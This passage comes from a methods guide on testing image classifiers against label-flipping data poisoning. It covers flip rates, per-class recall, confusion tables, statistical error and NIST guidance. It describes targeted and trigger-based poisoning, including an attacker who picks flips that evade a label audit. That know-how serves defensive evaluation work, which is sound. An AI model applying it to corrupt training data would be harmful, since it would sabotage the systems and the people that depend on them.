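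The tester should use more than one flip rate, because the ranking of the patterns by harm can change with the rate. At 5%, scattered flips of either kind are far too few to outnumber correct labels, so the patterns that affect every class should be repeated at 20%, 40% and 60%. Source-to-target flips can't go above 10%, because at that rate no correctly labelled dogs are left.

The test report should give the number of labels that actually changed and the full transition matrix. A nominal rate can mislead. For example, "asymmetric 40%" noise changes only 20% of CIFAR-10's labels. If the tester selected which images to mislabel, the report should also list those images, since the matrix does not identify them.

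In federated learning, the tester also has to say how the flips are divided among participants. *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (2026) trained networks with ten participants and varied the number of corrupt ones and the share of data that each corrupted. Two corrupt participants who flip 60% of their labels and six who flip 20% both produce an overall rate of about 12%, if everyone holds the same amount of data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 64.6% in the first case and 57.4% in the second, compared with 69.7% without flips. At overall rates of 8%, 16% and 24% too, spreading the flips over more participants always did more damage. This may be because fewer participants then sent updates based entirely on correct labels.

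#### When to measure accuracy

The test should report both the best accuracy during training and the accuracy at the end, because accuracy can fall when the model memorises wrong labels late in training. The tester should choose the best epoch using a separate set of correctly labelled images, not the test set, or fix the number of epochs in advance.

*Different Corruptions, Different Signals* reports the best accuracy between rounds 41 and 50. If accuracy varied independently from round to round with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten rounds would be about 1.5 points above their average. This bias grows with the variation, so it inflates the results of unstable models most. In Tolpegin and colleagues' federated experiments, source recall dropped sharply in rounds with many attackers, and a best-round figure would leave out those rounds.

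### Two models that each lose 5 points

Suppose a network trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels correctly classifies 90% of the test images in every class. It misclassifies 6% of dogs as cats and 6% of cats as dogs. Two attacks on the training labels produce Models A and B, each with an overall accuracy of 85%. Model A loses 5 points of recall in every class. Model B loses 50 points on dogs and none on other classes, and it classifies all the additional dogs it gets wrong as cats.

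A confusion table counts how often a model gives each label to images of each true class. The two tables below combine the eight classes other than cats and dogs. Each row covers 1,000 test images.

Model A:

| True class | Called cat | Called dog | Called one of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 850 | 65 | 85 |
| Dog | 65 | 850 | 85 |
| Each other class | 15 | 15 | 970 (850 correct) |

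Model B:

| True class | Called cat | Called dog | Called one of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 900 | 60 | 40 |
| Dog | 560 | 400 | 40 |
| Each other class | 10 | 10 | 980 (900 correct) |

Both models get 8,500 of the 10,000 test images right. But Model B labels more dogs as cats than as dogs, and its "cat" answers are right only 58% of the time, compared with 82% for Model A. The overall figure also depends on the test set having the same number of images in each class. If half the photographs in use were of dogs, Model A would still be right 85% of the time, but Model B only 65%.

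Other averages hide the difference almost as well. Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over the classes, is 85.0% for Model A and 84.6% for Model B, down from 90.0%. Khan and Abusaqer saw macro-F1 fall along with accuracy and concluded that their random flips had degraded performance broadly, not just in a few classes. With 20% of MNIST labels flipped, logistic regression lost 7.05 points of accuracy and 7.16 points of macro-F1. They are probably right, since the flips were random, but one or two badly damaged classes could also produce losses this similar.

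Tests should report the recall of every class and the class pair whose error rate rose most. In Model B, that pair is dog-to-cat, whose error rate rose from 6% to 56%. In Model A, no pair's error rate rose by more than about half a percentage point.

Class recall can still be too coarse. Vassilev and colleagues describe subpopulation attacks, which target a group of examples that share features or form a cluster. If poodles make up a tenth of the dogs and the model gets every poodle wrong, recall for dogs falls by about 9 points and overall accuracy by less than one. A tester who suspects such an attack can divide each class's test images into clusters and find the one with the lowest recall. The features used for clustering should not come from the network under test, because training on flipped labels can distort them.

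### Subtracting the clean model's errors

Some of a poisoned model's errors would have occurred without the flips, so the tester has to subtract the clean model's error rate for the same pair of classes. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, the clean network classified 6.1% of dog images containing the attacker's trigger as cats, but only 0.1% of truck images containing the trigger as deer. A poisoned error rate of 6.2% would therefore be an increase of 0.1 percentage points for the first pair and 6.1 for the second. The 95.7% in *Poisoned Acoustics* is hard to interpret because there is no reliable clean rate to subtract from it.

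The clean and poisoned models must have the same design, training schedule and test images, and differ only in their training labels. If the attack uses a trigger, the tester should run both models on images with and without it. A poisoned model that classifies dogs as cats in both cases can no longer recognise dogs, and may have learned nothing about the trigger. If the test includes a defence, the tester should also apply it to correctly labelled data, because deleting images can itself reduce accuracy.

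#### Zhao and Lao's class-level measures

Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, build this subtraction into two measures. For a class k, the change-to-target rate is

CTT(k) = (share of class k that the poisoned model assigns to the target) − (share that the clean model assigns to the target)

The change-from-target rate measures the loss of recall:

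CFT(k) = (clean recall of class k) − (poisoned recall of class k)

Their printed formula for CFT reverses the two terms, which would make a drop in recall negative, but their results count a drop as positive. As they point out, CFT can't exceed the clean model's recall, so a tester should report the clean recall too.

Both measures give the net change. If a poisoned model misclassifies 40 dogs it used to get right but now correctly classifies 30 others, CFT counts only the difference of 10. To find out how many answers changed, a tester has to count both groups.

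Zhao and Lao used these measures on an attack meant to ruin recall for trucks in CIFAR-10 and spare the other classes. They further trained an already trained network on a small set of images, half of them poisoned. Their attack alters the poisoned trucks to look more like trucks and less like airplanes to the network, and then labels them "airplane". It also strengthens the typical features of images from the other classes, which keep their correct labels. They compared it with two attacks that changed only labels. The table gives the loss of recall in percentage points. The last column is the plain average of the losses they list for the ten classes.

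| Attack | Trucks | Largest loss in another class | Average of ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of all poisoned images | 18.4 | 32.7 (deer) | 14.9 |
| Flip the labels of poisoned trucks only | 8.0 | 2.7 (dogs) | 0.3 |
| Alter the images as well | 51.1 | 5.3 (deer) | 5.5 |

The image-altering attack closely resembles Model B, with an average loss of 5.5 points and a loss of 51.1 points in one class. The first attack has the largest average loss but causes a much larger loss on deer than on trucks, so a tester who measured only the intended target class would have missed the worst damage.

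The number of flips was not held fixed across the attacks, so these results don't show that flipping one class is weak. If the poisoned images were spread evenly over the classes, flipping only the trucks changed about a tenth as many labels as flipping all classes. The 51.1-point loss doesn't measure the harm of label flipping either, because that attack also altered the images. Its labels appear to follow the same pattern as in the truck-only attack, which caused an 8.0-point loss, so most of the extra damage probably came from the altered images.

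### Chance differences between classes

A recall measured on a finite number of test images has a standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from which images happen to be in the test set. For a recall p and n images it is

√[p(1 − p)/n]

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a recall of 90% has a standard error of 0.95 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 92%. Overall accuracy uses all 10,000 images and has a standard error of 0.3 points at 90%. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so the standard error for one class is 3 points at 90% recall and 4.6 at 70%. A 3-point change in one CIFAR-100 class is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

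The tester can do better by comparing the clean and poisoned models image by image. Suppose poisoning makes a model get 40 of 1,000 dogs newly wrong and 20 newly right, a loss of 2 points. The standard error of that loss is

√[40 + 20 − (40 − 20)²/1,000] / 1,000 ≈ 0.8 points

It would be 1.4 points if the two models had been tested on separate sets of dogs. A loss of 2 points could then easily be due to chance, but it is hard to explain that way when both models are tested on the same dogs.

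#### Searching 90 pairs

Ten classes form 90 ordered pairs, such as dog-to-cat and cat-to-dog. Even if the flips affected none of them, a significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag four or five. The largest of 90 independent chance differences is about 2.5 standard errors on average. For a pair with a 6% error rate in both models, that is a difference of 2.7 percentage points when the models are tested on separate images. If the tester reported only the worst pair, this difference would look like a weak targeted effect.

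One correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 90 and require a result that chance would produce in fewer than 0.06% of tests. A simpler method is to find the worst pair in one batch of training runs and then measure only that pair in a fresh batch, where a chance difference will tend to disappear. The fresh runs should use different test images, because a difference caused by the choice of images could reappear when new networks are tested on the same ones. With CIFAR-10, the tester could search with half of each class's test images and confirm with the rest.

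All of this matters mainly for small attack budgets and for claims that a defence has removed the last few points of an attack's effect. It matters little for an attack as strong as the one on Model B, because chance does not produce a rise of 50 points.

#### Variation between training runs

Two networks trained on the same data differ, because training starts from random parameters and takes the images in random order. A larger test set does not reduce this variation, so the tester has to repeat the training. For random patterns, each run should also draw a new set of flips, or the result will reflect only one draw.

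Results for one class can vary much more between training runs than overall accuracy does. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, three networks trained after the class-average audit had an average overall accuracy of 91.9% on the dog-to-cat attack, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. They misclassified an average of 24.3% of triggered dogs as cats, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval around that average extends about 6 points in each direction. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would narrow it to about 2 points in each direction.

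This limit affected another of the paper's comparisons, in which two audits left attack success rates of 22.2% and 24.2%. Three runs of each were too few to show which was better. Three runs are enough to detect the collapse of a class, but not to rank two defences that differ by a few points. The clean model needs as many runs as the poisoned one, because its variation affects every difference calculated between them.

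#### Choosing which pairs to attack

Measuring all 90 error rates of a trained network takes almost no time, but running 90 different source-to-target attacks takes a long time. On the hardware used for *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, training one network took a median of 56 minutes. At that speed, three runs for every pair would take about ten and a half days on one graphics processor, at a single flip rate and without a defence.

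A tester can instead pick a few pairs of classes in advance, including some that look alike and some that do not. The same paper gives a quick way to compare pairs. For dog-to-cat, the measure is the number of training dogs for which at least half of the 20 nearest neighbours are cats. An attacker could relabel these dogs as cats without making them look out of place. The count was 265 for dog-to-cat, 82 for cat-to-dog, and zero for 29 of the 90 pairs, including truck-to-deer.

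The count is only a rough guide to harm. Among the three attacked pairs with a count above zero, the count ranged from 72 to 265, yet the attack success rate after the audit was between 24% and 25% for all three. Choosing pairs by their count is still better than trying several and publishing the worst.

### What official guidance asks for

Vassilev and colleagues note in NIST's taxonomy that monitoring standard measures such as accuracy, precision, recall and F1 usually lets a developer detect poisoning meant to cause general damage. This works for large losses across all classes, but for Model B it works only if the developer checks recall and precision for each class.

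NIST says the lack of reliable benchmarks makes results "routinely incomparable", because papers rely on different assumptions and methods. It wants researchers to try to break their own defences, and to measure accuracy, robustness and other properties together, since improving one can worsen another. Its discussion of evaluation doesn't specify flip rates, the number of training runs or which class-level results to report. The guidance is also voluntary, so a paper that reports only average accuracy under random flips breaks none of its rules.

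Recent papers follow no common standard for which metrics to report. *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* tabulates overall accuracy, and Khan and Abusaqer report macro-F1 as well. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* gives overall accuracy and the attack success rate on the source class, and it includes the clean rate for two of its pairs.

The advice to attack one's own defence is particularly useful for label audits. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* also tested an attacker who knew the audit's scoring rule and made only flips that the rule would rate as unsuspicious. When the attacker targeted the class-average check, that check caught 1.4% of the dog-to-cat flips, while the cruder neighbour check caught 58.5% of them. The class-average check had given the safest networks when the attacker did not know about it. The informed attacker could choose which images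 to flip but not their new labels, so one who could choose both might do more damage.

### Random flips and real annotators

Random flipping should remain part of the test. It needs no attack algorithm and works on any labelled dataset. Papers have used it for years, so new results can be compared with many earlier ones. It is also a fair model of some accidental errors, such as hitting the wrong key.

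Some evidence suggests that uniform random noise can stand in for human mistakes more generally. *LARP* (2025) studies how to filter a dataset before knowing which models will train on it. The paper repeated its CIFAR-10 experiments with labels from CIFAR-10N, which came from annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. It used the first label submitted for each image, and 17.23% of these were wrong. The results resembled those with uniform random noise. However, the experiment measured the performance lost by using one filter for several models, so it provides little evidence about which classes human errors damage.

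*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which introduced CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, used statistical tests and found that human errors depend on the features of the image and differ substantially from synthetic noise that depends only on the class. Annotators also used some labels more than others and tended to confuse images with similar features. Many training methods performed very differently under human and synthetic noise.

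Human errors don't match the usual paired patterns either. About 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100N are wrong, and *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* reports that 35% of the wrong ones name a class from the true class's group of five related classes, such as another kind of tree. That share would be about 4% (4 in 99) under random flipping and 100% under the standard asymmetric recipe for CIFAR-100.

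CIFAR-10N can serve as a check on realism if its human labels are compared with two controls. The first should flip 8,615 labels (17.23% of CIFAR-10's training labels) at random. The second should flip as many labels from each class to each other class as the annotators did, but on randomly chosen images. The difference between the controls measures the effect of which classes people confuse, and the difference between the second control and the human labels measures the effect of which images people mislabel.

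Testing on human labelling errors cannot replace testing on flips chosen by an attacker, because annotators do not pick the mistakes that do the most harm. Zhang and colleagues have published their BadLabel labels, and *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* provides three sets of backdoor labels for CIFAR-10, so a tester can include attacker-chosen flips without running either attack. However, these labels were not designed against the tester's own defence, so a defence that withstands them could still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.
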